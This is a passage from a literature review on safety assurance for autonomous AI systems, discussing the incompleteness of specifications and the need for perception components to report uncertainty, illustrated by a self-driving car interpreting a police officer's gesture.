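More recent work mostly accepts this limit. Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, uses information theory to argue that any specification of an ambiguous concept in the outside world is incomplete, and turns to bounds that physics enforces. A mechanical stop that limits how far the wheels can turn is one such bound. It works for a taxiing aircraft, but it doesn't help a car decide whether to obey an officer. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective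 assurance for AI-based autonomy*, examine the remaining gaps between the evidence for autonomous AI systems and the evidence for conventional safety-critical systems. They expect their proposed extensions to go only "some way" towards closing these gaps.

Zheng and colleagues argue in their 2026 research agenda that contracts for learned components record assumptions and intended properties but are not themselves guarantees. They add that the link between physical observations and concepts is often incomplete in open environments, and that perception alone cannot remove the resulting uncertainty. A component should therefore supply evidence, a measure of uncertainty and the conditions under which its answer is valid, and report "unknown" when its assumptions fail or the uncertainty is too high.

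If the perception component outputs "unknown" for an officer's gesture, the car could slow down and call a remote operator, which is much safer than guessing. But the component must first detect that it can't interpret the gesture. If the network classifies a raised hand as a greeting with high confidence, it will report a greeting and the car will drive on.
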